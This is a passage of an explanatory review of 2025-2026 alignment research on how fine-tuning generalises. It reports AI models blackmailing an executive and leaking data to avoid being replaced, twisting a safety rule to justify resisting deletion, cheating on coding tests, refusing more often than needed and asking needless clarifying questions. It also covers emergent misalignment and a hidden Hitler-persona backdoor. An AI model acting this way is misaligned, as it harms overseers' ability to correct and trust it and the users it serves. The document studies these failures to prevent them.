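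Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied what makes data suitable for fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at each problem, so it usually sees far more material than a model trained on a fixed set of demonstrations. When the researchers gave fine-tuning the same number of correct attempts as reinforcement learning, it generalised much better. When they instead matched the total number of attempts, right and wrong, available to each method, fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning. A careful mixture of sources also worked much better than demonstrations from one larger model. With both the matched total and the mixed sources, fine-tuning generalised better than reinforcement learning.

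*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticizes the conditions of the earlier comparisons. Chu and colleagues' demonstrations didn't include long worked reasoning, and another well-known study trained for a relatively short time. Many comparisons also measure whether training damages a model's existing abilities. This is separate from whether a newly taught ability carries over to new cases, and a method could do well on one and badly on the other.

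Other researchers accept the gap and try to close it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the demonstrations. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) changes the training formula to give less weight to examples that the model fits poorly. If either approach works, learning from demonstrations doesn't inevitably produce the gap.

The explanation based on data seems more convincing, because Hou and colleagues removed the gap by changing only the demonstrations. It also agrees with the calculation about the owner's corrections, in which a different example taught more than a repeat of the same one. A developer who wants an assistant to answer all thanks can probably teach it with demonstrations, as long as they cover enough people, favours and ways of saying thank you.

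However, these studies leave out the main difficulty of RLHF. A program can check whether an answer in a card game is right, but the score for a polite reply comes from a reward model or a user, and either may reward the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning could then generalise very well and still train the assistant to flatter users.

### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

If rewards for pleasing users can spread bad behaviour, rewards for good behaviour might spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits and had a language model write realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, so the reward depended on whether the response showed the trait, not on whether it would please a user.

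In one conversation, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier and asks whether it is real. The criteria reward the assistant for plainly retracting the claim and replacing it with statements the user can check.

The conversations covered 12 domains: health, education, law, business, engineering, science, mathematics, creative writing, art and music, games, national security, and AI research. The researchers trained all 15 traits together across these domains. The trait conversations made up 5% of the training, and the rest was ordinary reinforcement learning. A comparison model received the same amount of training, but all of it was ordinary reinforcement learning.

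The researchers tested seven of the traits directly, on conversations they had held out of the training.

| Trait | Comparison model | After trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness: claiming no more than the evidence supports | 0.371 | 0.542 |
| Transparency: making assumptions and doubts visible | 0.323 | 0.467 |
| Corrigibility: accepting correction, redirection or shutdown | 0.264 | 0.468 |
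| Planning for what could go wrong | 0.372 | 0.576 |
| Protecting the weaker party | 0.499 | 0.724 |
| Resisting decisions based on rank or dominance | 0.515 | 0.752 |
| Fairness: applying the same standard if the parties swapped places | 0.532 | 0.764 |

The other eight traits included patience, calm firmness in a conflict, respect for the rules of a task and giving useful advice in few words.

The more demanding test used 53 evaluations that others had built for other purposes, on topics such as deception, cheating at coding tasks and medical advice. The model with trait training did better than the comparison model on 44 of them, and it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three.

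### Transfer from health to coding

An outside evaluation may still resemble some of the training conversations, so the researchers trained another model only on trait conversations about health and tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It did better on 17 of them, and the average gain over all 19 was 11.3 points. One evaluation used coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating. The score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although no trait conversation had involved code. In a post about the paper, Jagadeesh and colleagues say this kind of transfer initially surprised them.

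In the reverse experiment, a model trained on trait conversations that excluded health and science still improved on evaluations of health and mental health.

In a further experiment, the researchers used the same trait conversations but scored the responses for general helpfulness and for following instructions. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits improved it significantly on seven. The conversations by themselves taught the model little about these traits. As with "You're welcome!" and silence, what a model learns from the same responses can depend on what they are scored for.

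### How far truthfulness carried

The model became more truthful in held-out conversations and did better on outside tests of honesty and deception, including MASK and DeceptionBench. But the researchers never trained truthfulness alone, so the gains in honesty may have come from the truthfulness conversations, the closely related ones about transparency, or the whole collection. The health experiment doesn't show which, because it limited training to one domain but not to one trait.

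The trained model refused to answer 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. A refusal can't deceive anyone, so refusing more often may raise a model's score without making it more honest. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models only on questions that both had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

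However, seven of those 20 evaluations measure traits that the model had practised. The average gain on the other 13 is about 0.06. Almost no gain remains on some tests closely related to truthfulness, with changes of −0.003 on deception in the model's written reasoning, +0.011 on deception about images and +0.002 on scheming. The score for deceptive use of tools did improve, by 0.072. This check may be too strict, since it leaves out cases where refusing is the right response. Even so, it suggests that on several tests of deception the model improved mainly by declining to answer more often.

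The effect also looks smaller in ordinary use. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used real ChatGPT traffic or similar data. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points, against about 11 on the rest. Real conversations are probably less extreme than tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, which leaves less room for improvement.

The lesson held up well when the researchers instructed both models to give careless and misleading medical guidance. The comparison model's average score over five health and mental health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both improved by about the same amount when the prompt asked for careful guidance, so the trained model had not stopped following instructions. It also resisted later fine-tuning on bad medical advice better than a model that had had no reinforcement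 learning. That comparison can't show whether training on the traits made the difference or whether any long course of reinforcement learning would have done the same.

Some of the new caution was unnecessary. In everyday conversations, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which is still low but amounts to about one more refusal in every 80 conversations. The criteria had asked for responses that were both careful and useful, and the researchers had designed the conversations so that a blanket refusal would not be enough.

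## Teaching the reasons along with the examples

In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that if a developer punished a model for lying about whether it had finished a Python program on time, the model might stop lying about that without learning the general rule "don't lie". He thought training could also turn out better or worse than this, but he gave a precedent for such narrow learning. For a while, ChatGPT refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but would answer if the question alternated between capital and small letters, because its training had covered only normal capitalisation.

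Alexander expected such training to produce "peaks" of good behaviour in the exact situations a model had practised, and "troughs" in situations unlike any of them. Developers would have to find the troughs and train them away one by one. They could search using *honeypots*, tests that offer a model a tempting opportunity to act unethically. Anthropic has since tried this on its Claude models, and has also tried examples that explain why the good behaviour is good.

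### The blackmail test

The honeypot scenario used in most of this work comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The model plays Alex, an AI agent that reads and sends email for a fictional company. Its instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests. Alex then learns from the emails that the company is adopting a more global outlook and will replace it later that day with a model that shares the new goals. It also learns from other emails that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair.

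Nobody told the model to blackmail Kyle, but the researchers made the honest alternatives look hopeless. The emails imply that employees have already failed to change his mind and that nobody can reach the chief executive in time. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies, and a few of them rarely resorted to blackmail. When the emails contained neither the threat of replacement nor the conflict over goals, no model misbehaved.

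The test is useful mainly as a measure of generalisation. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of conversations without tools, so running a company's email account alone was new to it. The rates don't predict how often an agent would blackmail someone in ordinary use, since the researchers built the scenario to leave no other way out, and Anthropic knew of no real case.

### Good conduct, with and without explanations

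Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail. They think that where safety training gave Claude no guidance, Claude fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

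The Anthropic researchers then compared ways of closing the gap. They measured the average rate of misconduct across three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%.

They first trained it on the same kind of situation as the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A judge model filtered out the responses that used the unethical option, which left about 10,000 demonstrations of good conduct. Training on these reduced misconduct only to 15%, even though they closely resembled the test.

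The researchers next added an instruction when generating the responses. In the most successful version, they told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. As in context distillation, they removed the instruction before training. They again kept only responses that resisted the temptation, so the actions were the same as before, but the responses now included more reasoning about the values behind those actions. Misconduct fell to about 3%.

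| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Misconduct on the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with more reasoning about values, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The advice data without its final rewriting step | 19% |

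The advice data is the most surprising entry, because in these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to disrupt without human approval, where the current limit is 10%. The assistant declines to name a new figure because the decision belongs with people who know the grid and are responsible for it. It asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the system act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

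The assistant's reasons for keeping people in charge of serious decisions also apply to an agent that would rather not be replaced, even though this conversation involves no blackmail and no threat to replace the assistant. After training on the advice data, the model considered blackmailing Kyle, rejected the idea as a betrayal of basic ethics, and accepted that the company was entitled to shut it down.

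### What the explanations contributed

The drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence that a demonstration can teach more than the action it shows, but weaker evidence that explanation alone caused the drop. Even without the added instruction, one sample response said that sabotage would compromise the assistant's integrity, so the comparison is between brief reasons and fuller ones. The instruction also named particular values, such as openness and respect for rules, so a response could improve because it followed better values, whether or not it explained them.

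The amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results.

To produce the advice, Claude first drafted a response under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. A new instance of Claude then rewrote the draft with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The drafts were also advice about ethical dilemmas, written with the constitution's values in mind, so discussing values was evidently not enough. The rewritten responses may have given better reasons, better advice, or both.

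Someone could separate these possibilities by training a model on the best responses with only the explanations removed. Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a test. Explanations also aren't the only way to teach a broad lesson. Jagadeesh and colleagues got good conduct to carry over from health to coding by rewarding traits.

### Why a near-zero score was misleading

Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on scenarios that closely resembled the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on such scenarios.

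This is what Alexander meant by a peak. The blackmail test was held out for Claude Sonnet 4, but much less so for Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on similar cases. A good score from Sonnet 4.5 therefore proves little about other cases, just as the tea owner learns little when the assistant says "welcome" for tea the next morning. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on cases similar to a test risky because it removes a warning sign but leaves most of the underlying problem.

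In a broader automated audit of bad behaviour, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better overall than the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots. The model trained on the largest honeypot dataset had matched the advice model on the three original tests, so those tests alone would have made the two methods look equally good.

The distance between a new situation and the training also matters. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post by a former neural network researcher, illustrates this with a network trained to recognise forks. If the training included forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is new but close to both. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further away. The blackmail test was close to Sonnet 4.5's training, like the fork with four tines, but much further from the training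 of the model that had only given advice.

### Reading the reasons before seeing the examples

Kutasov and colleagues also taught Claude the constitution by training it on documents, such as blog posts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, before any fine-tuning on conversations. With a large collection of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the other experiments because this experiment used a different starting model and the rate covers only the blackmail test. The constitution doesn't directly mention the test scenarios, and the stories weren't about blackmail, so the model had to apply what it had learned to a new case.

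Besides adding to the examples, documents can change what the same examples teach. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an experiment involving cheese. The method adds a stage called *midtraining* between a model's original training on large amounts of text and its fine-tuning on demonstrations. This stage trains the model on generated documents about its *model spec*, the general name for a document like Anthropic's constitution.

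In the demonstration conversations, the assistant expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These tastes could reflect a concern for affordability, a fondness for American things, or only a preference about cheese. Before fine-tuning, one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, was trained on documents that attributed the tastes to a concern for affordability. Another copy was trained on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations.

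The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in subjects such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these preferences less strongly.

"You should have said welcome" is just as ambiguous. If an assistant has read that people like to have their thanks acknowledged, it might learn from this correction to answer the owner's son when he says thanks. If it has read that a good host makes people feel at home, it might instead learn to say "welcome" at the front door. In the earlier probability calculation, the documents change the prior, so the same correction leads to a different rule.

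The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those* reports that documents had to explicitly present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning both wasn't enough. A document that says the assistant likes cream cheese because it is American would therefore teach more than one that praises American culture on one page and cream cheese on another.

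### The cheese experiment in six models

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models, as closely as the published materials allowed. They were concerned that documents full of pro-American opinions might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever it learned about cheese. They therefore calculated

effect = [T(documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese)] − [T(no documents, cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)]

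where T is how strongly a model shows the value in question. The first bracket is what the cheese conversations add for a model that has read the documents, and the second is what they add for one that hasn't. If the documents change what the cheese teaches, the effect should be above zero.

Testing two values in six models gave 12 results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, the effect was 0.16 for pro-American values but −0.04 for affordability, which was not clearly different from zero. Mistral's Nemo showed the opposite pattern, with 0.20 for affordability and only 0.01 for pro-American values.

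Some of the inconsistency may be chance, because Baines and colleagues trained each combination only once, whereas Li and colleagues trained four copies. Baines and colleagues also lacked some of the original data and scoring code. Even so, documents seem to guide what some models learn from examples but not what others learn, and a developer couldn't tell beforehand which kind of model it had.

### The same method on the company agent

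Li and colleagues' results on agents are much larger. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can undermine good judgment. They midtrained models on documents about this spec, then trained them on short conversations that followed it. In the tests, the models managed a company's email and could leak confidential data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced.

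For comparison, other copies were trained without the documents, on conversations that included the assistant's written reasoning before each answer. This baseline follows part of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

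The table suggests that training on the reasons separately first can add a good deal to training on examples that contain them. It doesn't compare reasons with no reasons, because the baseline contained reasoning too. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors said the researchers gave these documents to models that had already learned to act as assistants, unlike those in the cheese experiment. The method can therefore work both on a finished assistant and on a model not yet trained for conversation.

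The advantage over the baseline may shrink with more data. Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 without changing the documents. Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many conversations with written reasoning to reach a given result when it was also trained on the documents. But with enough conversations, the model trained without the documents caught up, and misconduct approached zero in both. At that point the test was too easy to show whether any difference remained. For a developer with plenty of good examples, the documents might only reduce the number needed for training.

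The test was also closer to what the model had been taught than the short conversations suggest. The setting was new, with long emails and tools, but the spec dealt with self-preservation and the test measured what a model would do to preserve itself. Kutasov and colleagues' result with the constitution is less dramatic but required a wider generalisation.

Baines and colleagues confirmed the main figures. They found misconduct rates of 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 in the published models, and 6% and 11% in versions they trained themselves. This check matters because the two Anthropic studies aren't independent of each other. Li and Wichers were in the company's fellowship programme, and three Anthropic researchers, Kutasov among them, worked on both papers.

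### Bare rules, reasons and more rules

Li and colleagues compared three versions of a spec. The first listed five rules without reasons. The second explained the values and motives behind each rule. The third expanded the rules into many sub-rules until it was as long as the second. Training used the same amount of text for each version.

Both longer versions led to better behavior than the rules alone. The researchers also looked for what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify something harmful. The Decoder describes a model arguing that its deletion would be an irreversible action, and that a rule against irreversible actions therefore requires it to resist.

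| Version of the spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |
| Five rules with many sub-rules | 12% | 2% |

The reasons worked better than the sub-rules here, especially with Qwen2.5. That makes sense, since someone who knows that the rule about irreversible actions exists to keep humans in control can see that it isn't meant to protect the AI from them. But policy misuse is the mistake explanations seem best suited to prevent. A model could also go wrong because it doesn't know what to do in some situation, and a detailed sub-rule might then help more than a reason.

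The experiment therefore supports adding reasons to rules but not replacing rules with reasons. The Decoder also reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human. Similarly, the descriptions in the mushroom guides applied to more cases than the instructions did, but they didn't always make clear what to do.

### When a few examples disagree

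All these experiments used examples that agreed with the documents. In a large company's training data, some examples will probably contradict them. A model might be trained on documents saying that honesty matters more than pleasing people, and then on a few conversations in which flattery earned a high rating.

Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented shipping business in which the model plays a clerk who assigns crews to trading runs. They trained some copies of the model on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which favours the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the copies on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice, so the examples were as ambiguous as the cheese preferences.

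In new cases where the policies disagreed, the models' choices depended on which documents they had read. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about profit. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

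In conversation, the charter model seemed unchanged. It still knew the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. A developer who tested the model only by asking about its values would have missed the change.

All 164 examples favored the same policy, so they weren't random errors. They were also the only examples that could distinguish the two policies. A learner that weighs evidence should give a few decisive cases more weight than thousands of ambiguous ones. The model may therefore have learned sensibly from its training data, though the result is bad news for a developer who hopes that documents will protect a model from faulty examples.

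On the company agent, the documents gave some protection against bad training examples. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good examples with bad ones and retrained Qwen2.5. With 2% bad examples, misconduct was 31% for the model that had read the documents and 65% for the one that hadn't. With 20%, misconduct in the model that had read them rose to 67%, about its original rate. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were bad.

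### Rules that no example shows

Teaching the reasons would be most valuable if it covered behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. The shipping charter had seven clauses that could decide a case. Baines and colleagues gave examples of only five, and the documents described the other two. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the clauses without worked cases of clerks applying them.

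They also invented a programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with a double semicolon. The documents covered eight unusual rules, and the examples used four of them. The table shows the models' use of each group of rules on problems designed to call for those rules, before and after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples.

| Model | Rules shown in the examples | Rules only in the documents |
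|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% → 83% | 48% → 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% → 88% | 60% → 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76% → 91% | 75% → 50% |

The models learned the rules that the examples contained and partly lost the others, which surprised the researchers. The models may have treated the examples as a complete picture of the language, and so treated any rule missing from all of them as one that nobody uses. Similarly, if an assistant had once read that it should answer all thanks, and its owner then corrected it only about thanks for tea, it could partly lose the general rule.

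However, neither setting gave the models much of a rationale they could use to infer a rule. The documents said the clerk's whole purpose was to follow the charter exactly, and no principle would let anyone work out that lines should end in double semicolons. These experiments show that describing a rule is a weak substitute for demonstrating it. They provide less evidence about whether a model that understands the purpose of several rules can work out the next one, which is the stronger claim in *Teaching Claude Why*.

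### What survives later training

Fine-tuning is usually followed by other stages of training. In a test with another model, Baines and colleagues replaced the ambiguous examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. The charter documents had increased charter choices by 34 points over a control when the model was trained on examples, but the increase was only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

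OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion before either Anthropic study appeared. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on about 230,000 documents describing AIs that behave well, and another copy on the same number describing AIs that behave badly. Both then went through reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training. On realistic tests of agents, neither copy differed significantly, on average, from one trained without such documents. The study didn't directly test Li and colleagues' method, because the documents were mostly fictional scenarios rather than discussions of a spec, and no demonstrations of good conduct followed them.

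Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Their environments rewarded the model for avoiding harm, as the constitution asks. OpenAI's rewards had little to do with the documents, and the shipping rewards didn't depend on whether the model was following the charter or pursuing profit. Lessons from documents probably fade unless later training reinforces them. Li and colleagues haven't tested their method under reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder.

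### Google DeepMind's assistant that asked too many questions

A team at Google DeepMind has also adapted both approaches. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a list of good traits and on conversations that display them. Most of the conversations gave advice on difficult problems. As in Anthropic's work, a model rewrote each response to fit the trait more closely.

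The conversations improved the model on all four tests of conduct in new settings. One tests whether an agent will do things like leak information when its goals or autonomy are threatened, and another has a user try to get a therapist to confirm his delusions. The documents improved the model on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which damaged its other abilities. Early versions of the model could list the traits when someone asked about important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team didn't compare explained examples with unexplained ones, so the results support Anthropic's training methods more than Anthropic's theory of why they work.

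The team also ran into over-generalisation. To teach the model when to check with a user before acting, the team generated conversations in which the assistant asked for clarification of an unclear request. Each conversation was reasonable, but after training on them, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

Google DeepMind's explanation is that if nearly all the data has the form "if X, then Y", a model can do just as well in training by learning "always do Y". Stephan and colleagues had designed C3PO to address the same problem. Google DeepMind now searches its generated data for patterns that occur too often, and mixes in ordinary conversations that don't call for the trait.

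## Narrow training that changes behaviour everywhere

Google DeepMind's model asked too many questions because its training examples were full of them. Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that none of the examples contain. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

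The dataset contained 6,000 requests for help with Python, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study at OpenAI. The assistant answered with insecure code that the users hadn't asked for, and it didn't mention the flaws. After training on this dataset, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

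When Betley and colleagues asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, about 20% of the answers were misaligned (harmful or malicious). Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that these eight were picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

### The same code for a class

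The flawed code alone didn't cause this. Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Code with flaws it doesn't mention | About 20% misaligned answers |
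| Secure | Ordinary code | Secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security | The same flawed code as in the first dataset | No broad misalignment |

The first and last datasets have identical answers, so the difference must come from the requests. A malicious assistant is much more likely than a helpful one to hide flaws in a user's program, but the two are about equally likely to write flawed code for a teacher who asks for it. By Bayes' rule, the hidden flaws are therefore much stronger evidence of malice. The model apparently learned from what the answers implied about whoever wrote them.

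The educational reason didn't remove the effect completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and again found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. But when they added a note to each question saying that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One model, asked about gender roles with this note, replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same note. For GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%, so the remaining effect depends on the model.

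### Ninety harmless answers

In December 2025, Betley and another group of colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which used harmless training examples. In one experiment, they wrote 90 questions about personal matters, with answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. They left out politics and never mentioned Hitler's name.

The model had 90 answers, and very few people would match all of them, even though each answer alone would match many. If, hypothetically, each answer matched one person in five and the answers were independent, just ten of them would together match about one person in ten million.

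All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. After training, GPT-4.1 still called itself ChatGPT and behaved well in normal conversation. When a question asked for the unusual format, the model sometimes said its name was Hitler and became broadly misaligned. In the version that Dubiński and colleagues tested, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the general questions. Such a trigger is called a *backdoor*, because the behaviour stays hidden from anyone who doesn't use it.

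Owain Evans, who worked on both of the original studies, described the results to Zershaaneh Qureshi of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in mid-2026. When the model was asked about its aims, its answer included reclaiming territory for Germany. His team got similar results with the biographies of US presidents, including early presidents, who have far less written about them online. A developer checking such examples one at a time would have no reason to reject any of them.

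Unlike the cheese experiment, where documents supplied the value behind the assistant's tastes, this one needed no documents because the model already associated the tastes with a real person. The effect can also occur when the dataset doesn't point to a real person. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on odd preferences in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This model also became misaligned on unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not.

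### A change of character

Evans's leading explanation is that training changes the character the model presents. A language model learns from text by and about all kinds of people, and developers train it to answer as one character, the helpful assistant. Training on examples in which the assistant writes sabotaged code shifts the model toward a character who would do that. Someone who is malicious only about Python and otherwise kind would be very strange, and hardly appears in the text the model learned from. A generally malicious character is much more common there, so the model starts with a higher prior probability for it. Evans also told Qureshi that nobody has a full explanation, since neural networks can learn very specific behaviours too.

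Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into features. Researchers interpret each feature by finding the texts that activate it most. Of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 that had become most active after training on bad advice or insecure code. They then strengthened or weakened individual features while the model was answering.

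The feature with the strongest effect responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. These changes are better evidence that the feature affects behaviour than a correlation would be. Several other influential features related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

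The explanation also fits what some reasoning models wrote before they answered. After reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code, a version of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training referred to a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

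### Doubts about the character and the size of the effect

The character may not be very consistent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned. Others gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned AI systems. The character account fits both results, because a harmful character can still think it is good, but it doesn't predict which one will occur.

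Domingues and colleagues call the cause contested. Besides the character account, they mention explanations based on the intent implied by the data and on the training process itself. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) summarises an argument by Soligo and colleagues that models learn broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one task. These accounts overlap considerably. The classroom control is direct evidence that implied intent matters, and a change of character may be how the model responds to that intent.

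Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with models trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became more misaligned both times, and three others did once. In five of the seven runs where the effect appeared, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping training early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task.

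Domingues and colleagues instead found no clear connection with size. They tested eight open models on 13 datasets, using eight kinds of bad behaviour such as deception, discrimination and flattery. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before training and 80% afterwards, Δ is 0.5, since it has used up half the room for getting worse. The averages ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Both ends of this range need some caution. The training method may have reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, and Ministral also lost some of its general ability, which can make answers look worse without any change in intent.

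The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion weights, so they couldn't check for a threshold at 200 billion, and most of their datasets contained something other than code. After training on insecure code, their models gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, which agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's results for small models. But the same models had become noticeably more discriminatory (Δ = 0.18), so a short list of questions can miss a real change. It can also exaggerate one, as the gap between 20% and 6% suggests.

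It is also uncertain how well further training repairs these models. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to fix a model almost at once, but most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in response length. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied.

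### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues turned the idea behind the classroom control into a general method, *inoculation prompting*. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, and removes the request after training.

In a simple test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

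For insecure code, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Training with this instruction made the model less evil afterwards than training without it, because the instruction already accounted for the bad code. The loss −log π(y|x) shows how this could work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives a flawed answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 50% with it. The instruction then lowers the loss from 4.6 to 0.7 before training begins, which leaves much less for training to reduce by changing the model's general character. The instruction has to describe the behaviour, however. Telling the model only that it writes code for users had no such effect.

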